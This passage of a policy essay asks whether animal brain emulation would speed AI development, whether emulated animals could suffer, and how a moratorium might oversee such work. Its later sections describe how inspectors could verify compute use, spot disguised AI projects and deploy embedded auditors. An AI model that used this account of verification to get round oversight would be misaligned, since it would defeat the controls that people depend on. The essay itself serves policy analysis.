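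A simulated cortex with working plasticity would be unusually useful for studying how brains learn. Experimenters could record every synapse while the model learned, and switch off one mechanism at a time to see which were necessary. They could not do this in a living mouse. They might find out what determines whether a synapse deep in the network grows stronger or weaker. AI developers decide how to adjust each connection by working backwards through the network to calculate its share of the error, but brains probably use another method. Experimenters might also find out how a mouse learns something new without overwriting what it knew before. Either discovery could interest AI developers, although it might not work better in software than their existing methods.

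One commenter under the post pointed out that people can have a model without understanding it. Developers can already read every number inside a language model, but this has not given them a theory of intelligence. A mouse cortex with billions of changing synapses could be just as hard to understand.

The author replies that another team could build on the mouse emulation without understanding it. They could multiply the emulation's cortex many times over and train the result like any other neural network. The enlarged version might be harmful even if the original was harmless however long it ran.

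This is the most worrying version of the argument, and nothing rules it out, but it would be expensive. About 700 mouse brains contain as many synapses as one human brain. By the time-based estimate, an emulation of that size would need about 14,000 H100s to run in real time, and far more to train quickly. A large AI company could afford that. But it would have to believe that the enlarged mouse cortex would learn better than an ordinary network given the same chips, even though the emulation would also have to simulate a great deal of biology that may contribute nothing.

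Researchers first have to work out the rules of plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on early funding for emulation posted on a forum in April 2026 under the name djbinder, explains why this is difficult. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and new ones form over days to weeks. To discover the rules, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses throughout, inside an intact brain. But the imaging methods sharp enough to show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so they can image each synapse only once.

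Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy different ones at different times to see what had changed. According to the memo, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need. Simulating the molecules is even harder with present software. A recent simulation of ten seconds of a single signalling pathway, in one of the tiny spines on which synapses form, took roughly ten days on one supercomputer node.

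The order of these steps partly supports the forum author. The discovery most useful to AI would come before the mouse emulation worked, because the emulation couldn't learn properly without it. But that discovery could also come from outside emulation projects. Neuroscientists already study plasticity in dishes and slices of brain for other reasons, such as understanding memory disorders, and they would continue if every emulation project closed.

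### Why mapping may be safer than reverse-engineering

Byrnes made the best-known case for brain mapping, one part of this work, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023; "x-risk" means existential risk). He distinguishes a brain's learning algorithms from what they have learned. He argues that, in machine-learning terms, a map of the cortex mostly records trained parameters and gives only indirect information about the process that trained them, so more maps would help AI developers only slightly.

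Byrnes thinks maps would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem. These regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind hunger and, he believes, the drives that make people care about one another. Each circuit has its own wiring and has to be studied separately, so cheap and abundant maps would save much work. Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives long before they understand the cortex. He fears that otherwise people will be able to build a brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions.

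A commenter on the forum post defends whole-brain mapping on the same grounds and refers readers to Byrnes's essay, so the comment isn't an independent opinion. The commenter adds that researchers carefully characterise about ten of the few thousand cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem each year, so covering them all at that rate would take centuries. The commenter also says that tens of thousands of papers already describe the cortex and that a small grant is enough to study one patch in depth, so a whole-brain project is unlikely to measure anything new about a patch.

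The commenter also doubts that anyone could run a brain without understanding it, and compares the attempt to simulating an old video game one transistor at a time. The commenter says that even the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way, while an engineer who understands the game's logic can reproduce it easily. If brains are similar, AI developers will have the necessary understanding before any emulation exists. For that reason the commenter agrees with the forum author that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would be harmful.

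They disagree about mapping alone. The author is unsure about it but points out that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and that publishing one would make partial emulations easier to build. The author also suspects that if research is safe because it avoids studying how intelligence works, it will, for the same reason, fail to solve the hardest AI safety problems. Byrnes's distinction seems sound for the cortex, since a map is a snapshot and can't show change. His hopes for the hypothalamus and brainstem are more speculative, because a map won't label the circuits for compassion and researchers would still have to identify them by experiment.

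Byrnes's case for mapping brains is also stronger for some animals than others. He would most like a human map, because he worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A mouse map would be a distant second, although it would develop the methods and show how a mammal's drives are wired. The case is weaker for a fly, which has no hypothalamus. Byrnes supports Eon Systems' work on connectomes but doubts that the company will manage to turn them into emulations.

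### What machine learning took from MICrONS

AI developers have had at least one clear opportunity to learn from a brain map. The MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex, now mainly a resource for neuroscientists, came from a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the programme in 2016 and committed about $100 million to it. The agency asked three teams to work out the algorithms that the cortex uses and build better machine-learning software from them.

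Machine learning has so far gained little from animal emulation research. In 2019 members of Andreas Tolias's team at Baylor College of Medicine trained an image classifier so that its internal representations resembled activity they had recorded in mouse visual cortex. This made the classifier somewhat better at handling noisy images. The improvement came from the activity recordings, since nobody had finished the wiring map yet.

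The April 2026 memo classifies 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience contributed to each. Five came after MICrONS launched, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the use of human feedback to train those models. The memo finds no meaningful contribution from neuroscience to any of the five. MICrONS itself relied heavily on machine learning to trace neurons through its images, so the programme has probably gained more from AI than it has contributed.

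Neuroscience directly led to only two advances on the list, the original idea of a neural network (1958) and convolutional networks for images (1989). Even convolutional networks copy the brain only loosely, because they apply identical connection strengths across an entire image, which real neurons have no known way of doing. The memo finds weaker links for five more advances, but some of these are weaker than they first appear. For instance, temporal-difference learning is famous for matching the behaviour of dopamine neurons, but its inventor published it in 1988 and the dopamine result came in 1997.

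This record counts against the claim that developers will use whatever neuroscience gives them. The forum author accepts the history but attributes it to brain research not having progressed far enough to offer much worth using. MICrONS can't settle the matter, because its complete map came out only in 2025. The map is also a snapshot of a cortex, so on Byrnes's account nobody should have expected a learning algorithm from it. The programme is good evidence that maps are safe, but it is poor evidence about models with working plasticity, because there were none for developers to copy.

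Investors still back the idea. According to the forum author, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to help find the brain's "core algorithm". If a mouse project discovered a useful learning rule, at least one well-funded company would want to use it.

### The estimate of one day

The memo includes the only published numerical estimate in this debate. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would make it arrive about a day sooner. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix containing the calculation, under the author's direction.

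Suppose human-level AI is *T* years away and neuroscience contributes a share *s* of the progress towards it. Neuroscience then accounts for *s* × *T* years of progress. If the world spends *S* dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, an investment of *I* dollars pays for *I* / (*S* × *T*) of that work. Multiplying the two gives the time saved, in years:

(*s* × *T*) × *I* / (*S* × *T*) = *s* × *I* / *S*

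The length of time, *T*, cancels out. The memo uses these values:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (*s*) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience (*I* / *S*) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time saved | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo labels the last row as days per year of AI development. That must be a slip, because the memo's algebra gives a total. If the label were right, the central estimate would be eight days over ten years of development, which is still short.

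The 3% is a judgement. A generous count of all 20 advances would give neuroscience a share of about 20%, but the memo finds a share closer to 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Its budget comparison suggests around 2%, because companies and governments spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience that deals with computation. Elsewhere, the same appendix puts that neuroscience budget at $1 billion to $2 billion. Using the $2 billion to $4 billion figure throughout would roughly halve the time saved.

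The formula treats every dollar spent on neuroscience as equally useful to AI. That is reasonable for a fly connectome, though it probably overestimates how useful one would be. It could far underestimate the usefulness of a project to find the cortex's learning rules. The memo averages over research that mostly doesn't succeed, whereas the forum author's argument is about research that does.

An average can also hide a small chance of a large effect. An expected saving of 0.8 days could mean that the money is certain to save 0.8 days, or that it has about one chance in 2,300 of saving five years and otherwise has no effect. The memo's high case allows for this kind of breakthrough. Its 10% figure assumes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years (0.2 × 5 years out of 10), which the memo describes as generous.

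The estimated speed-up grows with the cost of the project. Schons expects a first mouse emulation to cost $1 billion, for which the central estimate would be about a week. For a human emulation at $30 billion, the same formula gives nearly eight months, though it was never meant for a sum so much larger than spending in the rest of the field. A speed-up of a day is therefore a fair guess for a worm or fly programme, but it should not reassure anyone about a human one.

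The memo assumes that ordinary AI research continues. Under a moratorium, neuroscience would supply a larger share of whatever progress remained. Even if it were the only source of progress, $100 million of average neuroscience research would bring general AI about 25 days closer, and a $1 billion mouse project would bring it about eight months closer. Under the memo's assumptions, these are upper limits, but a mouse project that concentrated on plasticity could exceed them because it would not be average research.

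Defenders of emulation sometimes say that a ban on AI research removes this worry, because companies will advance without neuroscience while AI research is legal and can't use its discoveries once it is banned. The forum author answers that a ban is hardest to enforce against ideas. Someone can test a new learning rule in private on a few chips, and emulation research would be a legal way to produce such ideas, which would have time to accumulate during a long halt. This answer is persuasive for research on cortical learning, but much less so for a project that maps a fly's brain or tests which neurons make it groom.

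How much risk to accept depends partly on what the halt is for. The forum author mainly wants to delay advanced AI, and would not shorten a 30-year pause by two years for a 0.1% better chance of learning how to make AI safe. The commenter expects any pause to end, and wants slow projects to start early so their results are ready when people need them. A ten-year halt that began now would end before the commenter's target date for a basic human connectome, which is around 2040, or 2050 if money is short.

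## Whether an emulated animal could suffer

The reasons for oversight discussed so far concern harm to people. But an emulated mouse might be able to feel pain even if it posed no threat to anyone. If so, a painful experiment on ten thousand copies of it would cause enormous suffering, even if the work did nothing to advance AI. Limits on computing power or capability are a poor safeguard against this, because feeling pain may require little of either.

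*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes how a halt to AI development could lead to the mistreatment of brain emulations. In its fictional scenario, AI causes a series of catastrophes in the 2030s, and governments ban systems more advanced than the leading system of 2030. Brain emulation complies with the ban, so work on it continues. By 2080, a company has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and it then creates a human emulation called Emma. To make Emma safe, the company repeatedly erases her memory, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and induces fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts.

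Bradley and Saad don't offer this as a prediction, but its early steps are plausible. The MIRI draft would also allow most animal emulation while blocking more capable conventional AI. Bradley and Saad add that useful emulations are still far off, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount the emulations' interests. Now is therefore a good time to decide how to treat them.

### Sandberg's principle

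Anders Sandberg helped write the 2008 framework for brain emulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living ones. He says people should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge, 2026), and should treat a virtual mouse as they would a living one unless someone shows that it lacks the relevant properties.

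The argument rests on one possible mistake doing more harm than the other. Researchers who wrongly assume that an emulated mouse can suffer give up some experiments, but if they wrongly assume that it can't, they may torture it, perhaps in thousands of copies. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which Sandberg concluded that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

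If a virtual mouse suffers as a real one does, moving a painful experiment into software does not prevent the suffering. This seems to undermine one of the main reasons for emulating animals, which is to replace living ones in the laboratory. Sandberg answers that software allows better protection. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that his proposals include giving the emulation virtual painkillers and leaving out its pain systems. A programmer could silence the neurons that carry signals of injury without the side effects of a drug.

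Both protections require researchers to know which neurons to silence, and neither suits an experiment on pain itself. They also make the emulation less faithful, since pain affects how an animal moves, learns and sleeps.

Death is harder to judge by analogy. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal has died if identical copies remain. But if a researcher used a saved copy to restore a virtual mouse to its state before a painful test, the pain would still have happened, even though the mouse wouldn't remember it.

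Sandberg's principle also leaves open how accurate a copy must be for the principle to apply. It clearly covers a faithful mouse emulation but not the virtual rodent, whose controller isn't copied from a brain. The current worm and fly models fall somewhere in between.

### Birch on emulated animals

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, offers a test that can sort such cases. By sentience he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Since nobody can prove that another being has them, Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, replaces the question "Is it sentient?" with a choice between three categories:

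- A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to design precautions.
- An investigation priority falls short of that standard, but further research could plausibly change its status, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.
- Everything else is neither.

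OpenWorm led Birch to take artificial sentience seriously, after he read in 2014 about the Lego robot with a worm's wiring. He expected a full emulation to follow, but it never arrived. As an example of what the wiring map misses, he describes a neuron that helps the worm steer towards a smell. One part of the neuron's axon tracks the head as it swings from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A model that treats each neuron as a single point cannot reproduce this.

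Birch would treat even a perfect worm emulation as only an investigation priority, because he gives the living worm no higher status. He worries about the projects that would follow, which he calls OpenDrosophila, OpenZebrafish and OpenMouse. If an emulated insect, fish or mouse showed the same pattern of behaviour that made the living animal a sentience candidate, he would regard the emulation as a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on details too fine to affect behaviour, but thinks people should not risk assuming that it does. In Eliza Strickland's interview with him, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he called emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

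Birch asks for behavioural evidence first, whereas Sandberg's principle gives an emulation the benefit of the doubt. The difference matters most for emulations that don't yet work properly. A half-finished mouse might twitch incoherently and show none of the behaviour Birch looks for, yet still feel something. In Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, an emulation called Emma spends the equivalent of several million years in such a state while engineers adjust her brain. Bradley and Saad think it unclear whether she is conscious at first.

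Behaviour is better evidence of suffering in an emulated animal than in a chatbot. A language model is trained on many descriptions of feelings, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Birch calls this the gaming problem, and he thinks it does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations because they contain no information about what people find persuasive.

That is right for a brain made only of copied parts, but many current models also contain trained parts. Birch himself describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that grimace under pressure so that doctors can practise examining people. Nobody thinks the robots are in pain, because engineers programmed the expressions. If modellers trained a virtual fly on recordings of injured flies, its limping would show only that the training had worked. Limping would be much stronger evidence of pain in a model that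 nobody had fitted to produce it.

Birch wants regulation to always be stricter than current systems require, to allow for what may credibly come next. Otherwise the first sentient software could appear before society has discussed how to treat it, and its makers might experiment on it without limit.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Birch considers what such a ban might cover. One option is to cover every clear route to a sentience candidate, including emulating a fly or mouse brain and artificially evolving virtual nervous systems, as Park did, but this would leave out language models. The MIRI draft's coverage is almost the reverse. A government that adopted both could prohibit a fly emulation to protect the emulated fly, even after finding it harmless to people.

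Birch thinks Metzinger's ban deserves discussion but may go further than necessary. Emulations could teach scientists a lot about living brains, and with proper rules they might replace some animal experiments. He leans towards letting the work continue under licence, with independent review like that used for animal research. He would put both options to citizens' assemblies.

### The case against conscious software

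All of this assumes that software could feel anything. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. He disputes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever machine performs them.

Seth points out that a digital computer manipulates symbols according to rules. The order of the steps matters to the computation, but how long each one takes does not. Brains also involve continuous electromagnetic fields, precise timing and transmitters that drift between cells, which a computer can often approximate but not exactly reproduce. Other biological processes, such as metabolism, need particular materials. If consciousness depends on any of these, an emulation could perform all of a mouse's computations without feeling anything.

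He also thinks people are biased towards seeing consciousness in AI, because they regard language and intelligence as distinctively human and assume that anything with these traits is conscious. This bias is a good reason to distrust impressions that a chatbot is conscious, but it hardly applies to an emulated mouse, which cannot talk. People are more likely to underestimate the chance that the mouse is conscious, as Birch says they have long done with insects.

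One reply to Seth is a thought experiment in which artificial neurons replace a person's own and do the same job. According to Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about*, a person whose neurons were replaced while they were unconscious would wake up unable to tell which kind they had. If that is true, it is hard to see why living tissue should matter.

The thought experiment shows that Seth's view has a strange consequence, but it does not refute the view. The artificial neurons produce the same behaviour by assumption, so the person would report feeling normal even if all feeling had gone. Seth's supporters can also deny that anything other than a living cell could do everything a neuron does.

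*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* takes a position between the two. It argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, while a duplicate must have the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. On this view the hardware could matter, because a mouse model might be only a simulation on ordinary GPUs but come closer to a duplicate on neuromorphic chips.

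Seth's argument does not justify ignoring emulations. He says he has not shown that conscious machines are impossible, and that they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. An accurate emulation would be more brain-like than any other software, although it would still not be alive. Dismissing precautions entirely would require the certainty of Lori Marino, whose 2026 commentary on Birch's work is titled "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient". Few positions on consciousness have enough evidence to support that much confidence.

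### Evidence from living animals, and what the models copy

The evidence that insects are sentient is suggestive. Bumblebees will choose a hotter pad to reach sweeter sugar water, which suggests that they weigh harm against reward in advance. Bees and fruit flies also show something like mood. Experimenters teach an insect that one cue means a reward and another means a punishment, then present a cue in between. Stressed insects are less likely to respond to this cue as if it meant a reward.

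Fruit flies can also learn that a visual cue predicts an event after a delay, and distracting them during the delay disrupts the learning. In people, this kind of learning seems to involve awareness. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that the central complex, a region of the insect brain, does much the same job as the vertebrate midbrain, combining information about the animal's moving body, its surroundings and its needs. On some theories, this is enough for feeling.

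Birch concludes that all adult insects are sentience candidates, though he admits that other experts could reasonably limit the category to bees and fruit flies. He leaves out larvae, whose central complex is still developing.

The evidence is weaker for the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm will cross a dangerously dry surface to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. The philosopher Liz Irvine argues that the worm meets many of the usual criteria for pain. Birch is sceptical because the worm could make this apparent trade-off without comparing the smell with the danger. Researchers have traced the behaviour to a mechanism in which hunger makes the worm less sensitive to the danger, most likely through a single inhibitory connection.

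The present models contain little of this machinery in working order. The 2024 fly model covers the whole brain, so it includes the wiring of the central complex, but Eon's fly has no hunger or other bodily needs for the central complex to process. Minnick and colleagues' fly learned to avoid a smell, but this is weak evidence of feeling, because even single neurons taken from a sea slug can show a simple form of reward learning. Nobody appears to have tested a virtual fly for mood-like behaviour or for trade-offs between harm and reward. BAAIWorm has no hunger either, so it could not reproduce even the worm's simple trade-off.

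The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku may lack the part of the brain most important for feeling. Some theories place the basis of feeling in the midbrain, and under those theories even a very large simulated cortex would have no special status. The simulation would be a stronger candidate for feeling under theories that place that basis in the cortex, although its wiring is not copied from a mouse. A complete mouse emulation would contain both regions, so the main remaining reason for doubt would be Seth's.

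So none of these models is a sentience candidate by Birch's standard. The fly model could become one soonest, because modellers want to make it more realistic by adding the features it lacks, such as hunger and flexible learning. Running many copies would also take little compute. By the time-based estimate, one H100 doing 32-bit arithmetic could run about 16 fly brains in real time, so the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could run more than 250.

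### The gap in animal research law

The European Union's Directive 2010/63 protects live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, in research. Scientists need authorisation for any procedure that may cause these animals at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a needle inserted with proper veterinary skill. The directive does not cover worms or flies. It also does not cover emulations of any species, because software is not a live animal.

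The directive's boundary differs from Birch's for the two animals that Schons thinks are most likely to be emulated first, the zebrafish larva and the fly. The directive protects fish larvae once they can feed themselves, although Birch thinks sentience in young vertebrates needs more investigation. It does not protect adult flies, which he considers sentience candidates.

The gap would be clearest for a mouse emulation, because it would copy a protected animal. Researchers would need permission to record from the living mice that supplied the data, but not to run a painful experiment on the finished emulation, however often they repeated it. The directive requires scientists to replace live animals with other methods wherever possible, which encourages them to use emulations instead. That rule is sensible if the replacement cannot suffer, as with a cell culture or a simple computer model,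 but a mouse emulation might.

Legislators could close the gap by giving an emulation the same protection as the animal it copies. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed something similar for any AI that people have reason to think is conscious. Birch objects that an emulation could then be treated as badly as the animal, since some countries give laboratory rats no legal protection. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, although separate rules apply to federally funded laboratories.

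Equal treatment would also give an emulated fly almost no protection, because the law lets researchers do almost anything to a living one. Anyone who thinks an emulated fly deserves protection has at least as strong a reason to protect living flies, because there is much better evidence that they can feel.

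## Oversight for each stage of animal emulation

A student can run a worm simulation on a laptop. A whole mouse brain would need far more hardware, and it might learn or suffer, or reveal something useful to AI developers. Governments enforcing a moratorium could exempt all of this work, prohibit it, license it or require researchers to register it. As of early December 2026, no government or treaty draft appears to have proposed rules specifically for animal emulations. The grades and rulings suggested below are therefore new, although they use tools already in the draft agreement.

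### Four policies

A blanket exemption is the easiest policy to write and administer. With one clause establishing that a model of an animal's nervous system is not AI, neuroscientists could ignore the moratorium. This would suit today's worm and fly models, since none of them poses the dangers that justify a halt. But the clause would also exempt a future mouse emulation that learns, and perhaps the same emulation with its cortex enlarged a hundred times, unless the clause limited how far a mouse emulation could be modified and still count as a mouse. It would also give AI developers a reason to describe their products as emulations.

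Under registration, a laboratory would file a short declaration of which animal it was modelling, where the wiring came from, which parts it had trained and what the model could control. Officials would then know who was working on what and could notice when a project grew. The burden would be small. If the 5,000 or so people in emulation and overlapping fields worked in groups of five, and each group spent two hours a year on the form, the total would be 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

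A register can't stop anything, though, and for small models it would be unnecessary and impossible to keep up to date. In 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google released a complete wiring map of a male fly's nervous system, and hobbyists soon connected it to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that software engineers had it running *Doom*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes other projects in which the virtual fly worked in *Minecraft*, controlled a robot or traded cryptocurrency.

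Licensing would require permission before the work started. Inspectors could attach conditions, such as a limit on copies or a ban on internet access. Birch leans towards licensing because it could also protect the emulated animal. The main difficulty is finding inspectors who know enough about both neuroscience and machine learning. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) suggests modelling auditors inside AI organisations on the two resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. At that rate, the thousand groups above would need 2,000 inspectors, most of them watching harmless models. If licences worked like the draft's approvals for large training runs, either the United States or China could block the other's laboratories.

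The best argument for prohibition is that some discoveries are irreversible. Officials can't withdraw a learning rule that thousands of people have read the way they can switch off an emulation. A ban on large mapping projects would also be fairly easy to enforce, because these projects need many people and microscopes and take years.

A ban would mostly burden scientists with no interest in AI. To keep brain-like learning rules away from AI developers, it would have to cover much of the research on memory, including work on dementia, because that research could reveal the same rules. Schons thinks the other benefits of emulation might be even greater than its value for AI safety. It is also doubtful that a ban could be enforced. Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, says that verifying a research ban is one of the agreement's weak points. In the United States, a ban on publishing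 models could also face a constitutional challenge. Scher notes that people often cite *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s cryptography case, as showing that computer code is protected speech, although the case never reached the Supreme Court.

A combination of these would work better than any one alone. Small models would be exempt, large ones would have to be registered, and large ones that learn would need a licence. Only a few modifications would be prohibited.

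### Graded review in genetic engineering

Biologists have used a graded system of this kind for fifty years. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They agreed to match safety measures to the estimated risk of each experiment. The scientists also ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, as Scher and colleagues recount.

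The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than good laboratory practice, and the highest required a sealed facility. Today's biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, follow the same pattern. Committees at each institution review much of the work.

Regulators of emulation could adopt most of this approach. Nearly all projects would fall under the lowest level, and people who understand the science would handle routine cases. Regulators could also relax the rules if experience justified it, as the NIH did within a few years.

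The comparison with biosafety levels is weakest on containment. A laboratory can seal in a bacterium, but a researcher can remember a learning rule and use it elsewhere. Biosafety levels also draw on long experience of which microbes make people ill. Nobody has any experience with mouse emulations, so the first grades would be guesses. A biosafety committee only has to protect people from the organism, while a committee for emulations might also have to protect the emulated animal.

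The NIH guidelines also don't cover every company or hobbyist, because they bind only institutions that take NIH money. Scher makes a similar point about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. In 2014 the US paused only government funding for this research, though people often say it paused the research itself. A funding condition would reach most university neuroscience but might miss the private companies with the strongest interest in AI.

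### Tools the draft agreement already offers

The higher grades of review could use tools that Scher and colleagues designed for conventional AI. The first two columns of the table describe the draft, and the other two show how each tool might apply to emulations.

| Tool | What the draft allows | Possible use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carveout (Article IV) | Training above the usual limits, or a presumption of approval below them | Letting an emulated mouse keep learning | Does not lift the restrictions on research |
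| Inspector approval (Article IV) | US and Chinese inspectors at the site approve a training run in writing | Checking a mouse model before it starts to learn | Applies only above the monitored threshold |
| Controlled research (Article VIII) | Governments monitor the work, and the technical body can review it | Studying how the cortex learns | Covers only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
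| Embedded auditors (Article IX) | US and Chinese auditors work inside selected high-risk organisations | Watching a company that develops both AI and mouse emulations | Too few experts for routine use |
| Evaluations (Article XIII) | Officials test models from declared training runs | Comparing an emulated mouse with living ones | Aimed at dangerous abilities, not suffering |

The embedded auditors may suit emulation best, because the draft would send them to projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, such as an emulated mouse cortex that learns. Researchers could also ask the technical body's research division whether their work is restricted.

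The draft has no simple register for harmless research. The closest thing is each government's duty to stay in contact with people in adjacent fields, which could include keeping a register of large emulations. The draft also doesn't protect emulated animals, so a separate ethics committee would have to do that.

### Which features should trigger closer review

A good trigger for oversight separates the few projects that could do harm from the many that couldn't, and inspectors can measure it without relying on the laboratory's own reports. None of the seven candidates below meets both criteria perfectly.

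**Neuron count** is easy to check but is a poor measure of ability. An inspector can open the model's files, count the neurons and compare the total with the memory that the program uses. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has 9 million neurons and cannot steer anything, while a network with 19 control neurons has helped to keep a car in its lane. A laboratory could also lower its count by merging several neurons into one larger unit, so the inspector should count connections too. The count is still useful as a minimum threshold for oversight. A threshold of one million neurons would exclude worms, flies, zebrafish larvae and most models of small patches of cortex, but include any whole mouse brain.

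The draft already relies on computing use, which inspectors can check from power consumption, network traffic and repeat runs. Scher explains that they need to repeat only a small piece of a declared job, because if that piece matches, the rest is probably accurate too. Brain simulations are harder to repeat because many use random input, so the laboratory would have to record the random numbers. Even then, tiny rounding differences between chips can eventually change which neurons fire, so inspectors should compare short stretches. Computing use is a good reason to visit a facility, but it doesn't reliably show what an emulation can do.

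**Working plasticity.** In mammals this deserves the most weight, because a cortex that learns is the part of emulation most likely to interest AI developers. To test for it, an inspector would:

1. save the strength of every synapse and record how the model responds to a set of stimuli;
2. give the model a new experience, such as a tone followed by a reward;
3. let its activity return to rest, so that short-term effects fade;
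4. repeat the original stimuli and compare both the responses and the synapses.

If both show lasting changes, the model has long-term plasticity. If only the responses have changed, the model may be storing memories elsewhere, perhaps in the surrounding software.

Used alone, this trigger would greatly damage ordinary neuroscience, because students and memory researchers routinely simulate small networks with learning rules. It should apply only above the million-neuron floor. Someone could still discover an important learning rule in a small model or a dish of neurons, but the draft's secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries would suit that case better than licensing every small model.

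**Share of behaviour produced by trained parts.** A large share isn't dangerous in itself, but it shows which rules should apply. If training produces nearly all the behaviour, officials should treat the system as ordinary AI. To estimate what the copied wiring adds, an inspector could scramble it, leave everything else alone and see how far performance falls:

contribution of wiring = (score with real wiring − score with scrambled wiring) / score with real wiring

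The simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues reached 95% of its targets with real wiring and 18% with scrambled wiring, so by this measure the wiring accounted for about 81% of its success. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Eon's fly, whose trained body could hide a poor brain model.

The result is only a rough guide because it depends on the scrambling method. Some copied and trained parts may also work only in combination, in which case their contributions can't be separated. An inspector should try several scrambling methods and retrain the trained parts after each one. If retraining restores the performance, the copied wiring wasn't essential.

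**Success on tasks the animal never faces.** This can be a misleading sign of danger, though it sounds like the clearest one, as demonstrations with the male fly's wiring show. One of them played *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time with music. According to Mineault, its maker said it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others. It also made little use of what the fly saw. Most of the demonstrations whose source code Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensing to movement.

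Inspectors should therefore choose new versions of the task, forbid further training of the interface and repeat the test with scrambled wiring. If the emulation can learn, they should also count how many attempts it needs to learn the task. A mouse emulation that learned much faster than living mice, or learned something no mouse can, would be a reason to pause the project until officials understood why. With these precautions, performance on unfamiliar tasks is the best evidence of a dangerous ability, but inspectors can get it only after someone has built the system.

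**A physical body or network connection.** *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulated fly nervous system connected to a webcam and a small walking machine, whose motors stop after half a second without a command. Ordinary safety rules are enough for a machine like this. A body should trigger closer review only for large models, especially mammal emulations that learn, because they may behave in ways their makers haven't tested.

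Nearly every laboratory computer is online, so network access should be defined more narrowly, as the ability of the model's own output to leave the simulation, for example to place orders or run commands. An inspector can list every program and device that receives the output, disconnect the unnecessary ones and check the traffic logs.

**Running faster than real time or in many copies.** Speed alone would catch the wrong people. The simulation in *Fly Rig Anatomy* runs at 1.46 times real time on one consumer graphics card. Copies are routine in science too, and Minnick's team used twenty simulated flies. But in a mammal that learns, speed and copies both multiply experience, and in an animal that suffers they multiply suffering. One number can combine them:

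animal-years per year = speed relative to real time × number of copies

A hundred mouse emulations running at twice real time would simulate 200 mouse-years a year. They would need 4,000 to 60,000 H100s by the time-based estimate. More efficient software could reduce the arithmetic, but the emulations would still need over a thousand chips for memory alone, so they would be hard to hide.

To check the number, an inspector can compare the simulation's internal clock with an ordinary one and count the separate sets of neuron states in memory. It also matters whether the copies combine what they learn, because the result could then have more experience than any living mouse. The trigger is worth using for licensed mammals, both to limit this pooling of experience and to protect the animals, but not for flies that researchers run repeatedly to get reliable statistics.

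### Fidelity standards

Officials who treat an emulation as "only a mouse" need evidence that it is a faithful copy of one. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which it expected to share in the "medium-term future". Neither a published version nor an official standard appears to exist yet. The company said it would ask others for comments, which it will need because it would otherwise be setting the test for its own products.

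The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge focused on the same problem. The foundation acknowledges that researchers have no agreed list of criteria. For a fly, it would ask whether the model's internal compass and its transitions between internal states match those of a real fly. An upload of a particular fly would also need that fly's memories or synaptic strengths.

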